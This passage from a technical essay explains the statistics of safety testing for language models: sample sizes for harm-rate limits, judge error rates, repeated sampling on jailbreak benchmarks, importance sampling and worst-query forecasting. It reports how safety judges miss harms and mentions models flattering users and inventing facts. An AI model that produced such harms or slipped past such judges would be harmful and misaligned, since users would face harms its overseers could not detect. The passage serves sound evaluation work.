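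Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or an approximate one called the Wilson interval. They consider the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, wider than it needs to be. For a safety limit the extra width is worth having. The Wilson upper bound for a clean sample is about 2.7/*n*, so a tester who used it could stop at 271,000 outputs, but a system exactly at the limit would then pass 6.7% of the time instead of 5%. (A Bayesian bound that starts by treating all harm rates as equally likely is practically the same as the rule of three.)

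A report should also state whether its bound is one-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses exact intervals that split the permitted error equally between the lower and upper ends. At 95% confidence, this raises the upper bound for a sample with no harmful outputs to 3.7/*n*, and the number of outputs needed to 369,000. A mean limit sets only a maximum harm rate, so the one-sided bound is the right one.

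### The cost of allowing no failures

Suppose a developer has built a system with a mean harm rate of 1 in a million, a tenth of the limit. In 300,000 outputs it produces 0.3 harmful ones on average, so it has a 26% chance of producing at least one and failing the test.

As in the dispute over zero-tolerance limits, the remedy is a larger sample with a higher acceptance number. For an acceptance number *c*, the sample has to be large enough that a system at the limit passes only 5% of the time. With harm this rare, the binomial sum simplifies to

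$$\sum_{k=0}^{c} e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}=0.05$$

where *λ* is the number of harmful outputs to expect from a system at the limit. The solutions for *c* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3.00, 4.74, 6.30 and 7.75. Dividing *λ* by the limit gives the sample size:

| Outputs | Harmful outputs allowed | Passes a system at the limit | Fails a system 10 times better | Fails a system twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
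| 300,000 | 0 | 5% | 26% | 78% |
| 474,000 | 1 | 5% | 8% | 69% |
| 775,000 | 3 | 5% | 0.8% | 54% |
| 3.14 million | 22 | 5% | under 0.01% | 5% |

The last column shows that a system closer to its limit needs a larger sample to pass. A developer whose system has a mean harm rate of half the limit needs about 3 million outputs, roughly a third of a day's traffic, to be fairly sure of passing. If the rate is a tenth of the limit, 775,000 outputs are plenty.

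The same values of *λ* give upper bounds on the mean harm rate after the test. If one of 300,000 outputs is harmful, the 95% upper bound is 4.74/300,000, or 1.6 in 100,000. If two are harmful, it is 2.1 in 100,000.

Kaur also asks how far a result should shift the odds between two specific harm rates. If the rates are the limit of 1 in 100,000 and half that, a clean sample of 300,000 outputs is about 4.5 times as likely at the lower rate. Making it 10 times as likely takes about 460,000 clean outputs, and 100 times takes about 921,000. By this measure, a pass on the smallest plan is modest evidence that a system is comfortably inside the limit. But a single harmful output in 300,000 also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 2.2, because a system at the limit would be expected to produce three. Failing a system for that one output therefore means rejecting it on evidence mildly in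 its favour.

The tester has to choose the plan before seeing any results. Suppose a tester checks 300,000 outputs under a plan that allows no harmful ones, finds one, and then extends the sample to 474,000 under a plan that allows one. Each plan alone has a consumer's risk of 5%, but a system at the limit now has two chances to pass and does so 7.6% of the time.

### Several outputs from one query

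Drawing 30,000 queries and taking ten outputs for each also gives 300,000 outputs, but they may contain much less information. If a query's first output is harmful, its second is more likely to be harmful too. The usual measure of the loss is the *design effect*,

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of outputs per query and *ρ* is the *intraclass correlation*. This is 0 if outputs to the same query are no more alike than outputs to different queries, and 1 if all outputs to a query are the same, either all harmful or all safe. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, *ρ* was 0.258 with 20 outputs per prompt. The design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 outputs were worth only 407 independent ones.

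For harmful outputs, *ρ* is the variance of the query harm probabilities divided by *h*(1 − *h*). It is 0 for System A, whose queries all have a harm probability of 1 in 100,000. It is about 0.01 for System B, where one query in 1,000 has a harm probability of 1%, and 1 for System C, where one query in 100,000 always produces harm. All three are exactly at the mean limit, so each should pass a zero-failure test of 300,000 outputs 5% of the time:

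| How the tester gets 300,000 outputs | System A passes | System B passes | System C passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 queries, 1 output each | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 30,000 queries, 10 outputs each | 5% | 6% | 74% |
| 3,000 queries, 100 outputs each | 5% | 15% | 97% |

The consumer's risk is correct for any pattern of harm when the tester samples one output per query, but with ten outputs per query it depends on the pattern, which the tester doesn't know.

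Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of a clean sample. For System B with 100 outputs per query, that shortcut gives a 22% chance of passing, while the true figure is 15%. A worse problem is that nobody can estimate *ρ* from a sample with no harmful outputs.

The safe fix is to count queries instead of outputs. A query's chance of producing at least one harmful output in ten tries is never lower than its chance in a single try, so an upper bound on the share of queries with any harmful output is also an upper bound on the mean harm rate. If none of 30,000 queries produces a harmful output, that bound is 1 in 10,000, however many outputs the tester sampled for each query.

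Reports sometimes give too little detail for either calculation. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes taking five outputs for each of 328 prompts and reports four cases in which a response was worse than a standard refusal. That gives an estimated rate of 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per output is more relevant to users, but it can't be determined from the report because those four cases could involve from a handful to almost 20 of the 1,640 outputs.

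Queries can also be too similar to each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on mathematics problems made from templates. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Miller had earlier found that accounting for questions that share a reading passage could triple the standard error.

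Drawing single log entries at random mostly avoids this, but drawing whole conversations or writing 20 paraphrases of each query does not. Qiu estimates *ρ* from earlier test results, because a test concentrated on a few sources contains too little information about how sources differ. For average scores, widening the intervals this way restored their coverage to 93–98%.

### Samples weighted towards dangerous requests

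Most random queries are harmless requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets, and a tester may prefer to spend more of the budget on dangerous ones. This is legitimate if the tester knows how likely each query was to enter the sample. Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content violating its rules in this way, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. A risk score makes suspicious items more likely to enter the daily sample, and the estimate then gives each item less weight in proportion. For queries, the estimate is

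$$\hat h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{t_i}{p_i}\,y_i$$

where $t_i$ is the query's share of traffic, $p_i$ its chance of selection at each draw, and $y_i$ is 1 if the output was harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose a classifier marks 1% of traffic as risky, and 90% of the harm comes from that 1%. The tester takes 150,000 outputs from the risky group and 150,000 from the rest. A system at the limit of 1 in 100,000 then produces about 135 harmful outputs in the risky group and 0.15 in the other. Dividing 135 by 300,000 gives 45 in 100,000, which is 45 times too high. To correct this, the tester weights each output by its group's share of traffic divided by its share of the sample. Each risky output counts for 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each of the others for 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The weighted total is 135 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 1.98, or about 3.0, and dividing it by 300,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

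This estimate is more precise than one from a plain random sample of the same size, with a standard error of about 27% of the true rate instead of 58%. But oversampling weakens the conclusion the tester can draw from finding no harmful outputs. If 150,000 sampled ordinary outputs are all harmless, the harm rate among ordinary outputs in traffic could still be as high as 2 in 100,000. Ordinary outputs make up 99% of traffic, so the tester can only claim that the mean harm rate is at most about 2 in 100,000, which is twice the limit. Showing that the rate is within the limit takes 297,000 ordinary outputs, all harmless, no matter how many risky ones the tester adds. Oversampling can reduce the sample needed to show this only if the tester trusts the classifier about the queries it did not mark.

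The weighted total isn't a binomial count either, so the acceptance numbers above don't apply to it. One harmful output from the ordinary group counts as much as 99 from the risky group. For a system with a harm rate one-tenth of the limit, one such output would raise the estimate about eightfold, from 0.09 to 0.75 in 100,000. When Pinterest's figures jump, Dobi and colleagues have experts recheck the violations that most influence the estimate before accepting the change as real.

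None of this works for prompts written for a benchmark, because they have no known chance of being selected from traffic. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. They may still resemble real attacks, which are rare in ordinary traffic. But without some assumption linking benchmark prompts to traffic, a clean result on them puts no upper bound on the harm rate in traffic.

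### False alarms

So far we have assumed a perfect judge. If the judge instead wrongly flags 0.1% of safe outputs, it will raise about 300 false alarms among 300,000 outputs, while a system at the limit produces about three harmful ones. About 1 in 1,000 outputs will be flagged, and nearly all of those flags will be wrong.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), on the 21 automated judges that the education company MagicSchool uses, also warns that even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, false alarms far outnumber real failures and overwhelm reviewers. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their judge's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, and accept that it will miss some violations.

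Statisticians have a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula of 1978, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If the judge flags a share *p* of all outputs, catches a share *r* of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the safe ones, then

$$h=\frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in *r* and *f*, which the tester estimates from outputs that people have also labelled. The method works well when failures are common. Here, the number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 17, so the tester could not distinguish three harmful outputs from random variation even if they knew *f* exactly.

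The tester doesn't know *f* exactly. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that accounts for this. The test converts the limit on harmful outputs into a limit on flagged ones, *f* + (*r* − *f*) × limit, and then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in all the estimates. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, estimated from 10,000 outputs that people labelled safe. The system then passes if the judge flags fewer than 144 of the 300,000 outputs. A system that never produced a harmful output would average 300 flags, so it would almost always fail. One of the paper's examples uses a limit of 25%, where an error of this size in *f* would hardly matter.

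The practical solution is a second review of everything the judge flags. That means about 303 outputs, which a few people can read carefully, and the acceptance number then applies to the harmful outputs they confirm. The second review has to be very accurate too. If it wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, it adds three harmful outputs on average, and a perfect system would fail the zero-failure plan 95% of the time. (This is another reason to prefer a plan that allows a few failures.)

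Asking the same model again is a poor way to check its first rating, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this on answers that models marked as right or wrong. Ten ratings by the same model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### Missed harms

Reviewing the flagged outputs can't recover the harmful ones that the judge missed. If the judge misses 20% of harmful outputs, a system at the limit appears to have a harm rate of 0.8 in 100,000, and the tester needs 300,000/0.8, or 375,000, clean outputs. If the second reviewers then wrongly clear 10% of the harmful outputs that reach them, only 72% of all harmful outputs are counted, and the tester needs 416,000 clean outputs.

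Adjusting for harms the judge misses is easy once the tester knows the miss rate, but that rate is hard to measure. Checking a random selection of unflagged outputs is almost useless, because 10,000 of them from a system at the limit would contain on average 0.02 missed harms. The tester needs a collection of outputs already known to be harmful, perhaps from user complaints or deliberate attacks, and even then the estimate is rough. If the judge catches 40 out of 50, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true catch rate is at least 68%. Allowing for a catch rate of 68% requires a sample of about 440,000 outputs.

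Miss rates can also be much higher than 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge monitoring AI agents that handled customers' transactions recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, but according to the study, this result cannot bound the true failure rate without human labels. If a judge caught a fifth of harmful outputs, the zero-failure plan would require 1.5 million outputs.

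Testers would like to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for each new system. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid for different test material as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is really good or bad. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, accepts the mathematics but finds that this condition can fail badly. Fiedler measures judges by *r* − *f*, which is 0 for a judge no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. In one comparison, reusing the error rates produced an apparently confident result that the better model was worse.

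Safety judges have the same problem. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked a judge's labels on an AI agent's responses with and without a memory of earlier tasks. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses (4.5%) without the memory and 112 of 678 (16.5%) with it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,442 outputs, many of them distorted by attacks on the model, and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. A tester should therefore measure the judge's error rates again for each new system, using that system's outputs where possible. The second review provides most of the data needed to do this for false alarms, but the miss rate will usually have to be measured on harmful outputs from other sources.

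### Why the count cannot separate System A from System B

Even a tester who gets all of this right cannot tell System A from System B, because a sampled output from either system has the same 1-in-100,000 chance of being harmful. Under the plan that tests 775,000 outputs and allows three failures, each system passes 5% of the time.

Suppose the developers of both systems cut the harm by a factor of ten. Every query to System A now has a harm probability of 1 in a million, while one in 10,000 queries to System B still has a harm probability of 1%. Both systems pass more than 99% of the time. The tester has asked System B about 78 of these riskier queries, and 46% of the time none of them gives a harmful answer. They are in the tester's records among 775,000 others, and their safe answers look like the safe answers to other queries. Finding them requires asking the same query many times.

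## Checking how often a single query produces harm

A query with a 1% harm probability gives a safe answer 99 times out of 100, so a tester who asks it once will nearly always take it for a safe one. Checking a tail limit therefore means asking the same query repeatedly. The chance of seeing at least one harmful output rises with the number of tries:

| Outputs from one query | Harm probability 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
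|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 39% | 5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

By the rule of three, a 95% chance of catching a query takes about 300 outputs at 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%.

### Results from repeated sampling

Angell and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 3.13 million outputs per model (10,000 for each of 313 harmful requests). The requests come from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and its automated judge scores each output from 0 to 1. Angell and colleagues counted an output as harmful if it scored 0.75 or more.

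| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from a change in temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The single answer was greedy, which is practically the same as a temperature of 0, while the 10,000 answers were sampled at a temperature of 1.0. One sampled answer per request would have been a fairer baseline.

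The ranking of the models also changed with the number of outputs per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few outputs, but to more requests beyond about 1,000 outputs. This can happen when one model has more requests with a fairly high probability of harm and the other has more with a very low probability. Which model is safer then depends on how often people send the same request.

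The second column is a poor measure for a tail limit because a request with a harm probability of 0.01% counts the same as one with 50%. With 10,000 outputs per request, a tester can do better by reporting the share of requests in which more than 1%, or more than 0.1%, of outputs were harmful.

Counting any harmful output as a failure also makes the result depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. With one answer per request, none of their three automated judges found a failure. With 100 answers per request, a judge that only checks for the absence of refusal phrases marked all 50 requests as failures, a trained classifier marked 80%, and a language model with detailed instructions marked 50%. The researchers' own informal reading put the failure rate at about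 42%, so most of the increase found by the language model was probably real.

Other researchers recommend far fewer repeats. Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing one output per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends testing at least three. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) concludes that a moderate number often reveals most of the harmful behaviour observable in practice. These recommendations are compatible with the results from 10,000 outputs if the tests are meant to find different queries. Three outputs will usually expose a prompt that the model answers harmfully half the time, but they miss a query with a harm probability of 1% in 97% of tests. Testers should therefore choose the number of outputs based on the level in the tail limit.

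### Repeated sampling on AIR-BENCH prompts

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a benchmark-style test with repeated sampling. Both used the same 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark built from regulations and company policies. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The benchmark-style test took three outputs per prompt at temperature 0. The repeated test took 100 outputs per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

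In the benchmark-style test, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989. In the repeated test at temperature 0, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater counts any output as a failure unless it is both safe and coherent, and also shows how the comparison changes under narrower definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
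| Also not clearly refusing a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences between models. However, the benchmark score counts an unclear refusal as half a failure, while the failure rate counts it as a whole one. Under the benchmark's scoring, the 9,000 outputs from each model in the repeated test average 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS. These averages are still well below the benchmark scores of 0.978 and 0.989, although both tests used the same prompts and temperature. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and taking more outputs makes an average more precise but doesn't lower it. Something else probably differed between the two tests, so the study can't show how much of the change came from repetition.

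Broadwater also found that the estimated failure rates stabilized after 20 to 50 outputs per prompt. That is plausible for averages between 2% and 20%, but if a query has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output, a sample of 50 outputs will contain none about 61% of the time.

Testing at temperature 0 for convenience can give a misleading failure rate. When the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the failure rate barely changed for three of the models, but GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to 3%. Testers should use the same temperature as the product.

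### Retesting the flagged queries

Testing in two stages avoids most of the work of running every query 500 times, because nearly all queries are harmless. The first stage is the test for the mean harm rate, in which the tester draws 300,000 random queries from the log and samples one output for each. In the second stage, the tester runs each query that produced a harmful output another 500 times.

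For the three systems in the running example, the expected results are:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of harm | Every query at 0.001% | One query in 1,000 at 1% | One query in 100,000 at 100% |
| Harmful outputs in the first 300,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful outputs in 500 retests of a flagged query | 0.005 | 5 | 500 |
| Chance that the 500 retests find none | 99.5% | 0.7% | 0% |

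The second stage can distinguish these systems with about 1,500 more outputs. If the tester treats any harmful output in a retest as a sign of concentrated harm, that sign appears in 95% of tests of System B and 1.5% of tests of System A. When a test misses System B's concentrated harm, it is nearly always because the first stage flagged nothing to retest.

The plan works because the first stage selects queries in proportion to their harm probability. The 300,000 random queries to System B include about 300 bad ones, and about three of those give a harmful answer. None of the other 299,700 can. Bad queries are therefore 0.1% of the sample but 100% of the flagged queries. In general, if query *i* makes up a share $t_i$ of traffic and has a harm probability of $q_i$, the chance that a given flag came from it is

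$$\frac{t_i\,q_i}{h}$$

where *h* is the mean harm rate. Of two equally common queries, one with 1,000 times the harm probability is 1,000 times as likely to be the one flagged. (Train passengers give a similarly skewed picture of how crowded trains are, since most passengers are on the crowded ones.) The average harm probability of flagged queries is then

$$\frac{\sum_i t_i\,q_i^2}{h}$$

For System B this is 0.001 × 0.01² / 0.00001, or 1%, compared with an average of 0.001% over all its queries. The 1% figure is almost exactly equal to the intraclass correlation *ρ*, so the tester can also use the retests to estimate *ρ*.

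Real systems are likely to mix these patterns. Suppose half of the harm comes from a background risk on every query, and the other half comes from the one query in 2,000 that has a 1% chance of producing harm. About half of the flagged queries will then be these high-risk queries, and the plan will find at least one of them in 77% of tests.

The tester must leave the original harmful output out of the retest count. That output was selected only because it was harmful, so including it biases the estimate upwards. For one of System A's queries, counting one harmful output in 501 would give an estimated harm probability of 0.2%, 200 times the true figure.

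The retests also show how common the bad queries are. Because the first stage flags queries in proportion to their harm probability, dividing by that probability corrects the bias. In System B, three flags in 300,000, each from a query that produces harm about 1% of the time, imply that bad queries make up (3/300,000)/0.01 of traffic, or one in 1,000. The same three flags from queries that always produce harm, as in System C, imply only one in 100,000. These estimates are rough because they rest on three flags. For System B, the 95% interval runs from about one in 5,000 to one in 340, even if the 1% is known exactly.

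The plan is much better at finding concentrated harm than at ruling it out, because a query with a harm probability of 1% has only a 1% chance of being flagged when the tester asks it once. If the retests find no such query, 300,000 first-stage outputs support the claim, with 95% confidence, that at most one query in 1,000 is that bad. Markov's inequality already gives the same figure for any system within the mean limit. A tail limit of one in 100,000 requires about 30 million first-stage outputs, or three days of traffic. System A would then have about 300 flagged queries, and one or two of them would give another harmful output by chance when retested. The tester should therefore require at least two harmful outputs in a retest before calling a query bad.

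Even so, testing each query once takes the fewest outputs to find the first harmful one. A tester who instead ran each random query to System B 500 times would need about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one bad query. That is 1.5 million outputs, five times as many as the two-stage plan uses.

Whether 30 million outputs is too many depends on the system. Broadwater puts the cost of 11,250 short outputs, including the judge, at about $0.95. At that price, 300,000 outputs cost about $25 and 30 million about $2,500. Outputs from the largest models, or long sessions with an AI agent, would cost far more.

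A few practical details can spoil a retest:

- The tester has to replay the whole input, including the system prompt and any earlier conversation. A question that is harmless alone may have produced harm because of what came before it.
- The 500 outputs must be fresh draws. Broadwater warns that shared conditions on a server can make repeated outputs resemble each other, and a server that stores and reuses its answers would return the same one 500 times.
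- The flagged outputs need the same second review as in the first stage. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a harmless query has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in 500 outputs.

The result also applies only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful output by orders of magnitude.

### Importance sampling

A sample of 500 outputs is plenty at a level of 1%. But for a severe harm, the tester may want to know whether one query's harm probability is above 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 clean outputs. *Importance sampling* is a standard statistical method for estimating such small probabilities with fewer outputs. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that produces harm more often, then corrects for the alteration.

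The correction is a weight on each harmful output. If the original model gives output *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the altered version gives it with probability *g*(*x*), the estimate from *n* outputs of the altered version is

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. An output that the altered version gives 2,000 times as often as the original counts for 1/2,000. This is the same correction as for a sample weighted towards dangerous requests, applied to outputs instead of queries. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered version can produce every harmful output that the original can.

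Suppose a question about medicines has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, and the altered version makes every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely, so it answers harmfully 20% of the time. In 500 outputs from the altered version, about 100 are harmful, and each is given a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is 100 / 2,000 / 500, or 0.01%, with a standard error of about 9% of the true value. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million outputs to be that precise, and a direct sample of 500 would contain no harmful outputs 95% of the time.

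That is the ideal case, because the alteration raised every harmful answer by the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the variance into two parts, which shows what happens otherwise:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat q)}{q^2}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{D}{r}\right]$$

Here *r* is the share of the altered version's outputs that are harmful. The first term shrinks as harm becomes more common. *D* measures how much the mix of harmful outputs differs between the altered version and the original:

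$$D=\sum_x\frac{p_H(x)^2}{g_H(x)}-1$$

where $p_H(x)$ and $g_H(x)$ are the shares of all harmful outputs that are *x* under the original and the altered version. If the mix is the same, *D* is zero. If some harmful output is common in the original's mix but rare in the altered version's, *D* can be enormous.

Suppose half of the original's harmful answers about medicines give a wrong dose and the other half give a dangerous combination of drugs. The altered version is still harmful 20% of the time, but 19.9% of its outputs give the wrong dose and only 0.1% give the dangerous combination. *D* is then about 49, and the standard error with 500 outputs rises from 9% of the true value to 71%.

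A single test is also more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it, although the average over many tests is correct. In 61% of tests, the 500 outputs contain no dangerous combinations, and the estimate is about half the true value. When one appears, it counts for 0.05, about 200 times as much as a wrong dose, and the estimate is about one and a half times the true value.

The tester can't see this from the sample. When all the observed harmful outputs are wrong doses, their weights are equal and the estimate looks very stable. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual diagnostics can't detect harmful outputs that the altered version has missed, because they measure how much the observed weights vary.

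Longer outputs make the problem worse. A model's probability for an output is the product of its probabilities for each *token* (a word or part of one), so small differences compound. If the original gives every token a probability 1% higher than the altered version does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000.

### How much it saves

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same five models and 313 requests. Most of their estimates from 1,000 altered outputs per request agreed closely with those from direct sampling with 10,000. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than direct sampling, and estimating harm probabilities of around 0.01% with 500 outputs. The method also worked for two faults that arise on innocent questions, telling users what they want to hear and inventing facts. Its advantage over direct sampling was larger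 for the rarer fault.

The comparison is least reliable at low harm probabilities, where the method would be most useful. At a harm probability of 0.01%, 10,000 direct outputs contain one harmful output on average, so the reference figure is very rough. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests for which direct sampling found no harm. At 0.01%, that removes 37% of requests, and the reference figures for the rest are on average 58% too high.

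A later test on Llama-3.1-8B was less favourable. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran the method five times with 1,024 outputs on three kinds of request. Compared with direct sampling of 10,000 outputs, the average estimates were 31% lower for disinformation, 44% lower for hate and harassment, and 129% higher for illegal goods. Direct sampling with the same five runs would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, respectively.

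Liu and colleagues were proposing a rival method, but their figures also suggest what went wrong. For disinformation, 2.3% of the altered version's outputs were harmful, compared with 2.6% of the original's. An alteration that doesn't make harm more common can't reduce the number of outputs a tester needs to sample. A tester should therefore check *r* before relying on the estimate, and compare a few estimates with direct sampling on queries where harm is common enough to count.

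Their own method samples only from the original model. It generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the unfinished ones that look likely to turn harmful and drop some of the others. It adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays right on average. The improvement was modest in a test on toxic stories from a very small model, where the best version needed about half as many outputs as direct sampling and a simpler version needed more than twice as many.

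However, its samples remain usable if the definition of harm changes. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after sampling, importance sampling with a model altered for the narrower definition gave estimates 58% too low. The best variants of their own method were still within about 2%. An evaluator who uses importance sampling may therefore need a new altered model and a new sample each time the judge's instructions are revised.

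Yang and colleagues report much larger gains in efficiency for rarer events, those with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. Their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the work of preparing the altered version. But the events were particular tokens appearing in short texts from a small model, chosen because their true probabilities can be calculated another way, which isn't possible for harm that a judge has to recognise.

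### Limits on its use

Importance sampling as Angell and colleagues use it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Developers have this access, but outside testers of closed models can only send queries and read answers. These testers can therefore use only direct sampling or, if the developer lets them continue unfinished answers, the simpler version of Liu and colleagues' method.

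The judge's false alarms distort the estimate more here than in direct sampling. A refusal is usually more common under the original model than under the altered one, which gives it a weight above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such refusal among 500 outputs, the estimate rises by more than 0.2 percentage points, which is over 20 times a true harm probability of 0.01%. The estimate also leaves out harmful outputs that the judge misses, however many the altered model produces.

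The evidence also comes from small models giving single answers without reasoning first. Angell and colleagues gave formulas for models that reason before answering and for multi-turn conversations, but did not test them. Both cases involve much longer outputs, which makes it harder to keep the weights stable, and a conversation also requires a model of what the user says next.

Importance sampling would save very little in the two-stage plan, since the retests are only about 1,500 of the 301,500 outputs. It can't replace the first stage either, because it estimates the harm probability of a query the tester has already chosen. It is most useful for a short list of queries about severe harms, where even a 0.01% harm probability is too high and each query would otherwise need tens of thousands of outputs.

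## Estimating the worst queries outside the sample

If a test of 1,000 random queries and a day's 10 million queries come from the same traffic, the test has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the worst query of them all. Even the smallest test for the mean limit, with 300,000 queries, would include it only 3% of the time. A developer therefore has to estimate how bad the worst query will be from queries that are less bad.

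Jones and colleagues proposed a way to do this. They describe the risk of a deployment with three quantities. Two of them measure the tail: the *worst-query risk* (the highest harm probability among *n* queries) and the *behavior frequency* (the share of queries above a chosen harm probability). The third, the *aggregate risk*, is the probability of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of *n* queries once. It is a mean measure, because for *n* random queries it depends only on *n* and the mean harm rate *h*:

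$$1-(1-h)^n$$

Systems A, B and C, which all have a mean harm rate of 1 in 100,000, therefore have the same aggregate risk. For 100,000 random queries:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of harm | Every query at 0.001% | One query in 1,000 at 1% | One query in 100,000 at 100% |
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 1% | 100% in 63% of cases, otherwise 0 |
| Behavior frequency above 0.1% | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
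| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% | 63% |

System A has no bad queries, yet it is more likely than not to produce at least one harmful output in 100,000 queries. The chance rises to 95% over 300,000 queries and to practically 100% over a day's 10 million. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high probability of harm. A low forecast for the worst query therefore doesn't justify dropping the mean limit.

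### Extending a line past the sample

The forecast uses only the most dangerous queries in the test:

1. Estimate the harm probability *q* of every test query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *q*), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest counts as roughly 1 in 1,000, the second as 1 in 500 and the tenth as 1 in 100.
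4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those ten shares, plotted against the scores.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

If the fitted line is log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries above a score, the forecast for *n* queries is

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the share above a score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues expect this type because searching more queries for the worst one resembles training a model for longer, and training losses follow a similar pattern. This analogy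 doesn't prove that the line holds, so the line has to be judged by how well it forecasts.

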